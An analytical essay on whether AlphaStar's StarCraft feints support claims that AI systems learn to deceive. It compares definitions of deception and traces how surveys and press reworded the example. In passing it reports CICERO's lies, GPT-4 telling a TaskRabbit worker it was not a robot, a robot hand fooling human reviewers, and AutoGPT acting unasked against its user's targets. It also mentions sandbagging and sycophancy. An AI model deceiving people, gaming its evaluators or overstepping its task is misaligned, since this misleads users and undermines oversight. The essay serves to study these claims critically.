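# Game-Playing Agents' Feints as Evidence About AI Deception

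## What a feint is and what it would be evidence for

A feint is a visible move that draws an opponent's response to one place while the real effort goes elsewhere. Boxing has the fake punch and motor racing has early braking, to take two examples from Liu and Peng, in *Feint Behaviors and Strategies*. Programs that play competitive games have made moves that look like feints as well, and surveys of deception by AI systems cite those moves as evidence that such systems learn to deceive. The usual example is AlphaStar, which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built to play the strategy game *StarCraft II* and which beat two professional players in December 2018. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, list its feints next to the bluffs of the poker program Pluribus. (A bluff is an action, such as a large bet, that signals more strength than the player has.)

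How strongly a feint supports the surveys' conclusion depends on what "deceive" means. The conclusion also contains several claims of very different strength, and a feint may be good evidence for one and almost none for another.

### Learning to play in the fog

In *StarCraft II*, each player gathers resources, builds bases and armies, and tries to destroy the other side in real time. A fog of war hides whatever a player's own units cannot see, so a player has to send a scout to learn what the enemy is building. The researcher Churchill told Smithsonian Magazine that much of the strategy lies in working out what an unseen opponent could and could not have. Unlike chess players, who see every piece on the board, StarCraft players act on guesses about where the enemy's army is, and their opponents can influence those guesses.

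AlphaStar learned mainly by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make actions that led to high reward more likely. In a game, the reward can depend only on whether the program won or lost. Nobody tells the program which of its thousands of moves won the game, but over enough games, the moves that tend to go with winning become more frequent. The program often trains by self-play, playing against copies or earlier versions of itself.

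According to DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), the network first learned to imitate recorded games between humans, and after this stage alone it beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games. Copies of the network then played one another in a league for 14 days. DeepMind kept adding new competitors and freezing old ones, and reinforcement learning updated each agent from the results of its games. A single agent went through up to 200 years of play. DeepMind also gave some agents side objectives, such as building more of a particular unit, but the announcement describes no instruction to feint. Human players do feint, so the recordings probably contained examples for the network to copy.

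### One feint, step by step

In an invented game, the defender has a northern base, a southern base and one army, which can protect only one of the bases. The attacker has a small force and a large one.

1. The small force marches up to the northern base, where the defender's units can see it. The large force waits near the southern base, in the fog.
2. The defender concludes that the attack is coming in the north and sends the army there.
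3. The large force attacks the southern base, which now has no defenders. The small force retreats or dies.

Step 1 earns the attacker nothing, and may cost a few units. It pays only through step 3. Liu and Peng build their formal account of feints around this dependence. They treat a feint as a half-finished attack: it has to resemble a real one closely enough that the opponent defends in the wrong direction, and it is pointless without a follow-up. They therefore score the two together, roughly as

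short-term reward = Σ αₜrₜ (over the feint) + Σ βₜrₜ (over the follow-up attack),

where rₜ is the game reward at time t, the weights α are small and the weights β are large. The sum contains game rewards and no term for what the opponent believes. A learning algorithm that maximises something like it can come to favour the pair of moves because the second one scores, and for no other reason.

The same three steps can also occur without a feint. Suppose the attacker sent the small force north as the vanguard of a real assault, met the defender's army, and switched to the south because it was now empty. The defender's belief was true when it was formed. A replay might look identical in both cases.

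### Two ways to define deception

Park and colleagues define deception functionally: a system deceives when it systematically causes false beliefs in others and thereby promotes some outcome other than truth, whether or not it has beliefs or goals of its own. *AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024), the version published in *Patterns*, kept this definition almost word for word. The choice is practical, because philosophers dispute whether AI systems have beliefs and desires, and the survey is about risk. For that purpose, its relevant test is whether people would call the same pattern of behaviour deceptive in a human being. The word "systematically" excludes false beliefs that a system produces by coincidence.

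The intentional definition is older and stricter: deception means causing a false belief on purpose, which requires the deceiver to have something like beliefs and intentions. The philosopher James Edwin Mahon sets out the traditional version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). To deceive, on this version, is to cause a false belief intentionally while knowing or believing it to be false. Several consequences bear on feints:

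- Deception needs no words. Mahon takes from Kant the case of someone who packs a bag as though leaving on holiday, in order to catch a thief. A feint can therefore deceive, although it cannot be a lie, since lying takes a statement.
- "Deceive" is a success verb. If the defender ignores the small force in the north, nobody has deceived anybody.
- Hiding may not be enough. Some philosophers count it as deception to keep a person from learning a truth; Mahon replies that this arguably leaves the person ignorant rather than deceived. On his view the fog over the southern army is concealment, and the deceiving is all done by the decoy.

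According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued in 1977 that deception can be unintentional, so the functional definition has precedent in philosophy. Many philosophers disagree and prefer the word "mislead" for causing false beliefs, whether intentionally or not. They object that a definition without intention is too broad, because a white object that looks red under a coloured lamp would "deceive" whoever looks at it. Park and colleagues' definition excludes this case because the false belief promotes no outcome.

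The intentional definition seems useless for a neural network, because nobody can look up its intentions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) tries to solve this problem with a causal account of intent. On this account, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would have made the other action just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have started the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway. When a system's goals are unknown, researchers can apply a behavioural version of this test by fixing the outcome from outside and observing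 whether the agent changes what it does.

Ward and other co-authors had already used an earlier form of this idea to define deception. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) adopt that definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. One agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver does not believe it. They apply the definition to a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees this decides whether to attack, which benefits the opponent only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding attack and 1 point for the action that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak.

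If the opponent attacks whoever retreats, a weak signaller gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for defending, so it defends and the opponent takes it for strong. If the signaller were guaranteed that no attack would come, retreating would earn it 3 points against 2 for defending, and it would retreat instead. By the causal test, then, it defended in order to prevent the attack.

Belief is also defined by behaviour. The opponent counts as believing that the signaller is strong because the opponent acts as it would after seeing that the signaller was strong, and would have acted differently after seeing that it was weak. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so by the same test it does not believe that it is strong, and all three conditions hold. This definition of belief is also useful to those who define deception functionally, because they don't require the deceiver to have beliefs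 but still require the victim to have them, and in self-play the victim is another network.

### The same feint under both

In the two-base example, one trained agent might send a small force north only when the defender's army blocks its attack in the south. Another might send a small force north six minutes into every game, because this usually pulled the defenders out of position during training and became a habit.

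Both agents deceive under the functional definition, because their opponents regularly form a false belief that helps explain why training preserved the tactic. The causal test is to hold the defender's army in the north from before the small force leaves and see whether the agent still sends that force. The responsive agent skips the feint and attacks the south directly, so it had intended to draw the defender north. The agent with the six-minute habit sends the force north anyway. By this test, it did not intend to draw the defender away, even though it has the habit because the feint draws defenders away.

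Ward and colleagues discuss a real case of this kind. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player collects a coin that is normally at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on such levels, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Although training had rewarded the agent for getting coins, it did not intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, did adapt and passed the test.

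Passing the test is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the outcome tested is the defender's movement. An agent might have learned that the defending army moves north when a few units appear in a certain place, much as it might learn that a gate opens when a unit approaches, without representing anything the defender believes. This would still count as deception under the three conditions that Sahbane and colleagues apply, because their intention condition concerns the target's decision. It would not meet the traditional definition, which requires the deceiver to intend the false belief itself. Such a feint would be *model-free deception*, a misleading tactic that an agent keeps because it won in training, with no representation of what the opponent believes. In *model-based deception*, the agent chooses the tactic by predicting how it will change the opponent's beliefs.

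The behavioural test can also attribute an intention that the agent lacks. Ward and colleagues report that GPT-4, a language model, translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Naively applied, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Likewise, a StarCraft agent might keep its small force at home when an army is already waiting in the north simply because the force would die there. Ward and colleagues prove that behavioural and actual intent coincide only under strong assumptions, including that the agent acts optimally under every such intervention.

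Park and colleagues adopt the functional definition, but in describing the best-known example, AlphaStar, they write that it sends forces to an area even when it has "no intention of launching an attack there". Their definition does not need that phrase, and a reader could easily take it to mean that someone had established an intention.

### Four claims

Writers use game-playing agents to support at least four different claims.

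| Claim | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| Existence | Trained agents can behave in ways that mislead opponents. |
| Learning | Agents acquire such behaviour from training, without anyone programming it. |
| Intention | Agents represent an opponent's beliefs and act in order to make them false. |
| Generality | General-purpose agents will come to deceive people whenever deception serves their goals. |

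An agent that feints has not necessarily learned to feint, because a trained agent can contain hand-written parts. DeepMind points out that the best StarCraft programs before AlphaStar had such parts. Even a learned feint may have been copied from human recordings, which is much less surprising than an agent discovering feints because they win games. To tell which happened with AlphaStar, one would want to compare the network after the imitation stage with the network that came out of the league.

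The agent with the six-minute habit falls between learning and intention. Reinforcement learning gives a winning tactic the same credit whether or not the network tracks what its opponent thinks.

Generalizing from games to other settings is the largest step in the argument. Even a fully model-based feint happens in a game whose rules permit it, against an opponent who expects it, and the agent making it was trained with rewards for winning. The January 2019 version of AlphaStar played only one of the game's three races, on a single map. A general-purpose assistant is trained differently and deals with people who rely on what it tells them. Because the claim includes the word "whenever", instances of deception are not enough to support it. Its supporters also need to know what such agents do across the many situations in which deceiving would benefit them, including those in which they stay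 honest.

The claims also don't build neatly on one another. A general-purpose system could routinely mislead people through model-free habit, which would support the generality claim in the functional sense without adding support for the intention claim. Park and colleagues therefore have some justification for saying that work on the risk need not wait until the dispute over machine minds is settled.

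### How much an observation weighs

One can put the question of support more exactly with a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an observation favours a claim:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the claim is true) ÷ P(observation, if the claim is false)

A street is almost always wet at dawn after a rainy night and wet after perhaps one dry night in ten, so a wet street favours rain by about ten to one. We should then multiply our earlier odds of rain by this ratio to get the new odds. The same rule applies to any claim, and if the ratio is one, the odds should stay the same, however striking the observation is.

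Suppose a replay shows, beyond doubt, a trained agent performing a feint. This settles the existence claim, because the probability of such a replay would be zero if trained agents could not mislead opponents. The replay is weaker evidence for the intention claim. It is likely if the agent represents its opponent's beliefs, but it is also likely if training merely preserved a tactic that won, so the likelihood ratio may be not far above one. The replay alone is no better as evidence for the generality claim, because a game that rewards feints would tend to produce them whether or not general-purpose assistants ever come to deceive anyone.

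That example depends heavily on the words "beyond doubt." The ratio has to use the observation somebody actually made, and a commentator's remark that an agent feinted is a different observation from a replay that rules out a real attack abandoned halfway. Commentators can also call an abandoned attack a feint, which raises the ratio's denominator even for the existence claim.

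## How surveys and risk reports use the game examples

Park and colleagues list more than a dozen AI systems that have learned to deceive other agents. They divide these into special-use systems, which developers train for a single task, and general-purpose systems such as language models. AlphaStar's feints appear among the special-use systems, between the broken alliances of CICERO, Meta's program for the board game *Diplomacy*, and the bluffs of Pluribus. Park and colleagues use the whole list to show that AI systems "learned how to deceive", so the AlphaStar example mainly supports the claim about learning.

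### AlphaStar in the survey

The 2023 preprint describes the feint in two ways. In the opening summary, AlphaStar pretends to move its troops one way while "secretly planning" a different attack. The passage on StarCraft covers only the decoy, forces that AlphaStar sends somewhere as a distraction without intending to attack there. Both descriptions go further than the preprint's functional definition requires, because words such as "pretend", "secretly" and "intention" belong to the intention claim.

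Park and colleagues write that AlphaStar's "game data demonstrate" the feinting, but they cite a news article rather than replays or statistics drawn from them. Kelsey Piper wrote the article for Vox in 2019, under the headline "StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game. Google's AlphaStar AI crushed it."

In the survey's next sentence, the authors write that such deceptive abilities helped AlphaStar defeat 99.8% of active human players. They cite a different source, the *Nature* paper by Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind. Piper's article is dated 24 January 2019. The *Nature* paper came out late that year and reports the ranking of a later version of AlphaStar, so Piper cannot have been describing that version's games. The word "helped" also adds the causal claim that AlphaStar would have won less often without feinting.

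The authors had better evidence for some of their other examples:

- For CICERO, they went through the game transcripts that Meta had released and found deception that Meta's paper had not reported.
- For a negotiating agent, they quote its developers at Meta, who wrote that it had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design".
- For Pluribus, they rely on a video of one hand, which Carnegie Mellon University published with its announcement.

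The difference probably comes from the project's history. According to the statement of contributions, it began as a critique of Meta's claim that CICERO was honest, and grew into a general survey largely at the suggestion of Dan Hendrycks, a co-author. A survey this broad cannot re-examine every case, and a news article may well be accurate, but the words "game data" make the AlphaStar example look as though somebody had examined it the way the authors examined CICERO.

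Park and colleagues are more careful about a simulated robot hand. OpenAI researchers trained the hand to grasp a ball by rewarding it when human reviewers, watching through a camera, approved. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it appeared to be grasping the ball. This is model-free deception. Park and colleagues note that it arose although the system was not explicitly aware of the reviewer, and they attribute it to the structure of the training environment. The same explanation might fit AlphaStar, whose training rewarded winning, but they do not raise it in that case.

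"AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions" argues in an appendix that some AI systems may have beliefs and goals, because attributing these to a system is often the best way to explain its behaviour. The appendix discusses conversational cases, in which CICERO excused an absence by claiming to be on the phone with a girlfriend and GPT-4 told a worker on the TaskRabbit website that it was not a robot. It does not apply the argument to StarCraft.

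### From the preprint to the press

The journal *Patterns* published the survey on 10 May 2024. The preprint's abstract describes the special-use systems as "built for specific competitive situations". The published abstract omits this phrase and changes little else in the sentence. It still calls the systems "special-use", so readers shouldn't mistake AlphaStar for a general-purpose system, but people who read only the abstract no longer learn that these systems were built to win contests.

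Shorter accounts drop more of the context. In their summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the authors write that reinforcement learning agents trained on strategic games "have learned to bluff and feint". The plural "agents" is fair if it covers Pluribus and AlphaStar together, but AlphaStar is the survey's only example of an agent that feints. Park, Goldstein and colleagues keep the preprint's wording about feints in a post on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research. The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans* makes the most modest claim. It lists feinting in StarCraft II among the things AI systems have learned and doesn't mention secret plans.

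Cell Press, which publishes *Patterns*, issued a news release headed "AI systems are already skilled at deceiving and manipulating humans". The Australian science news site Scimex carried it under its own headline, *Byte-size lies: AI has mastered the art of deception*. The release drops AlphaStar's name, making it one of several "other AI systems", and leaves out the fog of war. It also adds a purpose for the faked attacks, "in order to defeat opponents".

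Reporters then added claims about what the opponents believed. ScienceAlert's *AI has already become a master of lies and deception, scientists warn* says AlphaStar made human players believe it was going one way when it was going the other. Live Science's *'Master of deception'* says it "tricked its human opponents". Any definition of deception requires a victim with a false belief, so this addition matters, but ScienceAlert's account includes neither a replay nor a statement from a player who was fooled. ScienceAlert does concede that deception in games is somewhat minor.

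### Two surveys from 2025

Longer works on AI risk also reused the example. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of the textbook AI Safety Atlas, lists deception first among the dangerous capabilities of AI systems. It gives AlphaStar one sentence, between CICERO and GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker. The sentence follows the summary in the 2023 preprint almost word for word, but it drops "secretly" and the mention of the fog of war. It also changes "an alternative attack" to "alternative attacks", which suggests that AlphaStar did this repeatedly. The sentence has no citation, although the one before it, on CICERO, cites Park and colleagues.

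The example also fits poorly with Grey and Segerie's definition of deception as a mismatch between what a model's internal representations suggest and what the model outputs. To show that AlphaStar's feint was deceptive in this sense, someone would have to look inside the network and find that it represented the real attack in the south while its units moved north. A record of the units' movements would not be enough. The survey that Grey and Segerie appear to follow in using this example defines deception functionally, so it does not require evidence from inside the network.

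Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) made larger changes in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, a survey led from Peking University. They treat the feint as a separate category, alongside bluffing, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests). Their one example of a feint is AlphaStar, which they say manipulated the fog-of-war system "to show false troop positions" and concealed its real offensive. Their source is DeepMind's announcement of AlphaStar, whereas Park and colleagues cited Vox. Chen and colleagues cite the *Nature* paper only when they introduce the program.

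The new details change the account of what AlphaStar did. In the feint that Park and colleagues describe, AlphaStar sends real troops to one place, and the opponent sees them correctly but misjudges where the attack will come. "False troop positions" suggests that the opponent saw troops where there were none, and "manipulating" suggests that AlphaStar interfered with the fog, when it could only take advantage of the fog as any player can.

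Chen and colleagues also state that successful feinting takes "a deep understanding of opponent psychology". This is the intention claim, presented as a general truth about feints, and an agent that sends out a decoy from habit is a counterexample. The claim also fits badly with their own definition of deception, which deliberately leaves out intention. They define a signal as deceptive if the receiver's response benefits or could benefit the sender, the response is rational given what the receiver believes, and that belief doesn't match the sender's own. The last condition assumes that the sender has a belief, so applying it to AlphaStar would require some account of what AlphaStar believed about its own attack.

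Chen and colleagues also use a more practical test to separate deception from hallucination, the false output that language models produce by mistake. A deceptive signal becomes more likely when it benefits the sender, it recurs in similar situations, and controlled interventions show that it changes what the receiver believes and does. Researchers could run this test on a StarCraft agent by counting how often it sends a decoy when the enemy army is in the way and when it is not, then removing the decoy from some games to see whether the defenders stay put. Chen and colleagues report no such measurement in their entry on feints.

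The table shows the wordings side by side. "Claim served" is the claim that the example is used to support in its context, however strong or weak the evidence is.

| Text | Wording | Source given | What changed | Claim served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, preprint summary | "pretend to move its troops in one direction while secretly planning an alternative attack" | Piper's Vox article | Starting point | Learning, in the language of intention |
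| Park and colleagues, preprint passage on StarCraft | "dispatch forces to an area as a distraction" | Piper's Vox article, for what "game data" show | Adds that feints helped AlphaStar beat 99.8% of players | Learning, in the language of intention |
| Scimex, Cell Press release | "fake attacks during the strategy game Starcraft II in order to defeat opponents" | The survey | Drops AlphaStar's name and the fog; adds a purpose | Existence |
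| ScienceAlert | "making human players think it was going one way" | The survey | Adds what human players believed | Existence |
| Grey and Segerie | "pretending to move troops in one direction while planning alternative attacks" | None | Drops "secretly" and the fog; makes the attack plural | Learning, in the language of intention |
| Chen and colleagues | "show false troop positions while concealing real offensive maneuvers" | DeepMind's announcement | Adds false positions and manipulation of the fog; replaces Vox as the source | Existence, in the language of intention |

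These passages should not count as separate pieces of evidence. Cell Press and ScienceAlert were reporting on the survey, and Grey and Segerie's wording suggests that they took their sentence from it. All of them would probably have written the same thing if Piper had mistaken an abandoned attack for a feint, so the repetition is almost no evidence that the feint was real. Chen and colleagues cite DeepMind's announcement instead, and could be adding new evidence if it describes such a feint. Settling that requires checking the match records and what DeepMind wrote about them.

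### Feints that the surveys leave out

Besides AlphaStar, people have credited feints to OpenAI Five, which played the team game *Dota 2* against professionals, and to pairs of simulated wrestlers that learned by self-play to push each other out of a ring. Writers on AI deception seldom use these examples. Neither appears in Park and colleagues' survey, Grey and Segerie's section on deception, or Chen and colleagues' entry on feints.

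Grey and Segerie do cite one self-play experiment, but as an early form of power-seeking. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to lock movable blocks into place as barriers, and the seekers learned to get over the barriers with ramps. Grey and Segerie count this as power-seeking because the agents took control of objects, even though they were rewarded only for hiding and finding. In both this argument and the one about feints, training rewards an outcome and agents learn a worrying way to achieve it that nobody asked for.

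*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with two other colleagues, also appears to leave StarCraft out. Its evidence that AI systems can learn to deceive seems to come from CICERO and the robot hand.

Heather Roff, a researcher who had worked on ethics at DeepMind, used no game examples in her earlier article for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, *AI Deception: When Your Artificial Intelligence Learns to Lie* (2020). She argued that intent requires a theory of mind, meaning an ability to reason about what others believe and want, and that the AI agents of the time lacked one. She thought they could still learn to deceive, because an agent among other agents might find that hiding resources or giving false information benefits it, without understanding what deception is.

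Roff's examples are hypothetical: software that spreads misinformation to protect a network, swarms of robots that evade detection on a battlefield, and a tax assistant that leaves out some of its user's income. To support her statement that agents can learn "all sorts" of deceptive behaviour, she cites a book on trickery in war, a taxonomy of robot deception, a paper on white lies and one on designing deceptions to defend information systems. Judging by their titles, none of these works describes an agent that learned to deceive through training. She still concludes that AI systems "already do deceive".

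AlphaStar would have been a useful example for Roff's article in 2020, since her claim is about what learning can produce and AlphaStar is a program that learned. Her article also shows that the claims can be separated before citing any example. She says a theory of mind would make deception "much more likely", and so treats it as a future development to prepare for. Park and colleagues and Chen and colleagues use a similarly undemanding definition of deception, but their descriptions of AlphaStar read as though it already had a theory of mind.

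### From feints to risk and regulation

Park and colleagues return to AlphaStar twice after their list of examples, first when they discuss how humans might lose control of AI systems. They argue that autonomous systems may acquire goals that nobody intended, that power over people would help with almost any goal, and that deception is a way to gain power, whether by persuasion or by force. As an example of force, they note that Iraq used decoys and model tanks in the First Gulf War "in ways analogous to" AlphaStar's feints.

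The example adds little to this argument. Military history already shows that decoys work, so AlphaStar adds only the existence claim, that a trained program can produce a similar move. The paper uses other cases to support the more disputable steps, about unintended goals and the pursuit of power. In one, a user asked AutoGPT, a program built on ChatGPT, to research advisers who were marketing improper tax avoidance schemes. It did so, then decided on its own to try to alert the British tax authority. This may not indicate what more capable systems would do, but it is closer to the risk in question than a feint is.

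AlphaStar matters more to Park and colleagues' proposals for regulation. The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as minimal, limited, high or unacceptable risk. It bans unacceptable-risk systems and imposes special duties on high-risk ones. Park and colleagues propose that systems capable of deception should count as high or unacceptable risk by default. Developers of a high-risk system would have to test it regularly for deceptive behaviour, keep automatic logs of its outputs, share technical documentation with regulators before deployment and allow for human oversight, among other things. They also want the law to make developers delay deploying any AI system until reliable tests show it is trustworthy.

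Taken literally, the default would cover a program that feints in a video game. The authors reject the view that AlphaStar and CICERO need no regulation because they have no obvious use outside their games. They argue that the capabilities developed through the research behind the two systems "can contribute to the future proliferation of deceptive AI products and open-source models", and conclude that such research needs oversight too.

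Unlike the generality claim, this argument does not require AlphaStar itself to deceive anyone outside StarCraft. Instead, the people who built it, or others who read their papers, would carry its methods into new products. Such transfer is plausible, since AI research often reuses methods, but the argument includes no case in which work on AlphaStar led to a deceptive product. The example given is again CICERO, where an ethics board might have asked whether Meta should study cooperation with humans through a game of world conquest.

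The feint also supports the argument less than it first seems to. Developers could most easily take from AlphaStar a way of training agents through self-play, which would be just as available if AlphaStar had won all its games by direct assault. To show that the feint itself matters, one would want evidence that an agent trained to feint is easier to turn into a system that deceives people than an equally capable agent that never feinted.

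The press release almost leaves out the intermediate step of research. It paraphrases Park as saying that AI systems cheating at games may seem harmless but can lead to "breakthroughs in deceptive AI capabilities", which can "spiral into more advanced forms of AI deception". A reader could easily take this to mean that the game-playing systems themselves will progress to deceiving people. "Cheating" is also the wrong word for moves that the rules allow.

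The recommendation also changes in emphasis. The preprint offers high risk and unacceptable risk as two possible categories for deceptive systems. In the Cell Press release, Park prefers a ban and recommends the high-risk category "if banning AI deception is politically infeasible at the current moment". His claim about the causes of deception is much narrower, however. He says deception generally arises because a deceptive strategy "turned out to be the best way to perform well" at a system's training task. This adds a condition to the learning claim, and StarCraft easily meets it. The claim supports a forecast about general-purpose agents only to the extent that their training also rewards deception.

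Grey and Segerie write that there are already signs that AIs can learn to deceive us, and that this could be a severe risk if people hand over decisions believing that the systems will act as intended. This warning requires only that some systems can learn to deceive. Even so, AlphaStar is a weak illustration of the risk, because its opponents had not entrusted it with any decision.

Chen and colleagues come closest to making the generality claim. According to their abstract, systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably engage in deceptive behaviors" when outside conditions trigger them. They base this on a theory adapted from research on occupational fraud, in which deception needs an incentive, an ability and an opportunity. Their reasoning does not rely on AlphaStar. They then describe five levels of risk, from misled users to runaway systems, and discuss bluffing, sandbagging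 and sycophancy, but do not mention feints again.

The game examples best support a recommendation near the end of Park and colleagues' survey. They advise developers to choose training tasks carefully, because deception tends to emerge when reinforcement learning agents play competitive games such as *Diplomacy*, StarCraft II and poker. For research on cooperation, they suggest collaborative games instead. This advice depends only on the learning claim, and one well-documented learned feint would support it.

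Park and colleagues add that it is "not so surprising" for systems to become deceptive in environments that select for deception. This point limits what AlphaStar can show about other systems. Developers do not train language models mainly by having them win contests, and Park and colleagues write that it is harder to say how to make these models less deceptive.

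## What the StarCraft and Dota match records support

DeepMind's announcement of 24 January 2019, which Chen and colleagues cite for AlphaStar's feints, does not contain the word "feint" or describe a decoy. DeepMind wrote it mainly to explain how it had trained the program. The closest tactic it mentions is "sacrificing two Oracles to disrupt an opponent's workers and economy". Oracles are flying units that kill workers quickly, so the visible attack does the damage itself. Players call this harassment. It can also pull defenders out of position for a second attack, but DeepMind doesn't mention one.

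DeepMind also names two risky, "cheesy" strategies that its agents favoured early in training and gave up later: quick rushes with Photon Cannons or Dark Templars. Dark Templars are invisible to a player who has no detector. Such a rush works if the opponent fails to notice it in time, which on Mahon's view is concealment rather than deception.

Citing DeepMind instead of Vox therefore adds no evidence, and the surveys' claim still depends on Piper's article.

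### The January matches and the Vox article

AlphaStar played its first professional opponents in private. According to the timeline in AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, it beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch five times on 12 December 2018 and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz five times a week later. Both sides played Protoss, one of the game's three races, in all ten games. TLO played a different race, Zerg, professionally, although DeepMind puts his Protoss in the top league as well. DeepMind kept the results secret until a public show on 24 January 2019, where MaNa played one live game against a newer prototype and won.

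Piper's article is dated the day of the live stream, which left little time for anyone to study the replays first, though DeepMind may have briefed reporters in advance. A blog post by pbokelly (2019), *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game*, quotes the article's opening paragraphs, which describe the game, the live stream and the results but don't mention feints. The passage that Park and colleagues rely on must therefore come further down. If Piper was reporting what a DeepMind researcher had found in the games, the passage is better evidence than if she was passing on a commentator's remark. If she was observing that StarCraft players in general use feints, it is not evidence about AlphaStar. Park and colleagues paraphrase the article, so their readers can't tell which of these it was.

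### Two versions of AlphaStar

The 99.8% figure comes from *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), which describes the program that played TLO and MaNa as "a different, preliminary version of AlphaStar". The two versions differed in most of the ways that could affect tactics.

| | Agents shown in January 2019 | Agents of October 2019 |
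|---|---|---|
| Races and maps | Protoss against Protoss, one map | All three races, four maps |
| View of the game | Every visible unit at once, except in the live game | A movable camera, as humans have |
| Speed | About 280 actions a minute on average, with bursts above both professionals | At most 22 actions in 5 seconds |
| League training | 14 days | 44 days |
| Opponents | Two professionals | Online players who did not know whom they faced |
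| Result | 10 wins, then a loss in the live game | 61 wins in 90 games |

In its October post, DeepMind adds that the second league started only from agents trained to imitate humans, not from the agents of earlier experiments. If a January agent had discovered a feint, the October agents could not have inherited it and would have had to discover it again or copy it from human recordings. Park and colleagues' claim that feints helped AlphaStar against 99.8% of players therefore needs evidence from the October games, and Piper's article cannot provide that evidence.

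AlphaStar's 99.8% figure is a ranking, but Park and colleagues write as though it were the share of players it defeated. Blizzard, the company that makes StarCraft, rates players by their results and their opponents' ratings. AlphaStar's rating was higher than those of 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Defeating that many people would have taken almost 90,000 games. The final version played 90, and Scientific American reports that it won 61 of them, about two in three, against high-ranking opponents.

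### What DeepMind measured

Vinyals and colleagues' paper does not discuss feints, bluffs or deception, and DeepMind's October post does not mention them. This is weak evidence that AlphaStar never feinted, because the researchers were not looking for feints and their measurements would have missed them. They summarised a player's strategy by the first 20 units and buildings and by what else the player had during the game. A feint depends on where units go, so two games could have identical summaries even if only one contained a decoy.

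DeepMind's experiments bear on whether AlphaStar would have discovered a feint or copied one. Before any reinforcement learning, DeepMind trained the October agents to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and then 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. With imitation alone, the agents ranked above 84% of human players. Reinforcement learning then rewarded wins, but DeepMind also penalised an agent whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitating network. If human players feint in the recordings, this penalty would have helped preserve the habit through all 44 days of reinforcement learning.

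In a smaller version of the training, Vinyals and colleagues varied the use of human data and compared the results on an internal rating scale:

- Agents trained without any human data reached 149 points.
- Agents that only imitated humans reached 936.
- Agents that started from imitation and then learned by reinforcement, with no further use of human data, reached 1,020.
- Agents trained with the penalty and with rewards for following human openings reached 1,540.

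So the agents learned a great deal from playing one another, but mostly stayed close to human play. AlphaStar is therefore a poor example of what the surveys use it to suggest, that competition itself teaches agents to deceive, even if it did feint.

Reinforcement learning could also have taught AlphaStar a feint fairly directly. During training, a second part of the network estimated the chance of winning from each position, and the algorithm used these estimates to decide which moves had been good. DeepMind gave this part both players' observations, including information hidden from the agent. The agent plays real matches without that information. In a separate test, agents trained this way won 82% of their games, against 22% for agents trained without the opponent's information. If a decoy draws the defending army north, the estimate can rise as soon as the army leaves the southern base,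 so the algorithm can credit the decoy long before the game ends. This would be enough to produce model-free deception.

### How commentary supplies a purpose

At the January show, DeepMind presented recordings of the December games with commentary. A commentator has seconds to explain what is happening, and the quickest way is to name a purpose, such as faking an attack or buying time. This is fairly safe with human players, who do plan feints, but with a program it involves guessing how the program works. A journalist who repeats the commentary may report that guess as a finding.

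Even technical readers depended on this kind of source. Irpan (2019), a machine-learning researcher who used to follow professional StarCraft, referred readers to a video by the commentator Artosis and to MaNa's stream for analysis of the strategy. Both know the game far better than most AI researchers do and can judge what a move achieves, but their expertise doesn't extend to why a neural network made it.

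AlphaStar's style may have made mistaken reports of feints more likely. TLO said of the October version that it "knows exactly when to engage or disengage". An agent that often advances, then withdraws because it evaluates the fight as unfavourable, will make many movements that look like the first half of a feint.

In the live game, as The Escapist describes it, AlphaStar was marching a massive army towards MaNa's base when MaNa flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base. They could do only limited damage, but AlphaStar's whole army turned round to deal with them. MaNa flew them away when the army arrived, waited until it had set out again, and brought them back. A viewer who watched only AlphaStar's army would have seen it threaten an attack and then withdraw, but it withdrew because MaNa had lured it home. This is the clearest diversion in the published accounts of the matches, and MaNa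 used it against AlphaStar.

A hypothetical example shows how much such look-alikes matter. Suppose 100 advances in AlphaStar's games end in a withdrawal, and 10 are feints while 90 are abandoned attacks. A commentator calls 8 of the feints and 18 of the abandoned attacks "feints". The word then has a respectable likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, but only 8 of the commentator's 26 reports are correct. The existence claim needs only one correct report, so many reports from careful observers would still be some evidence for it. But a single report, passed on without the game or the minute, would probably be wrong.

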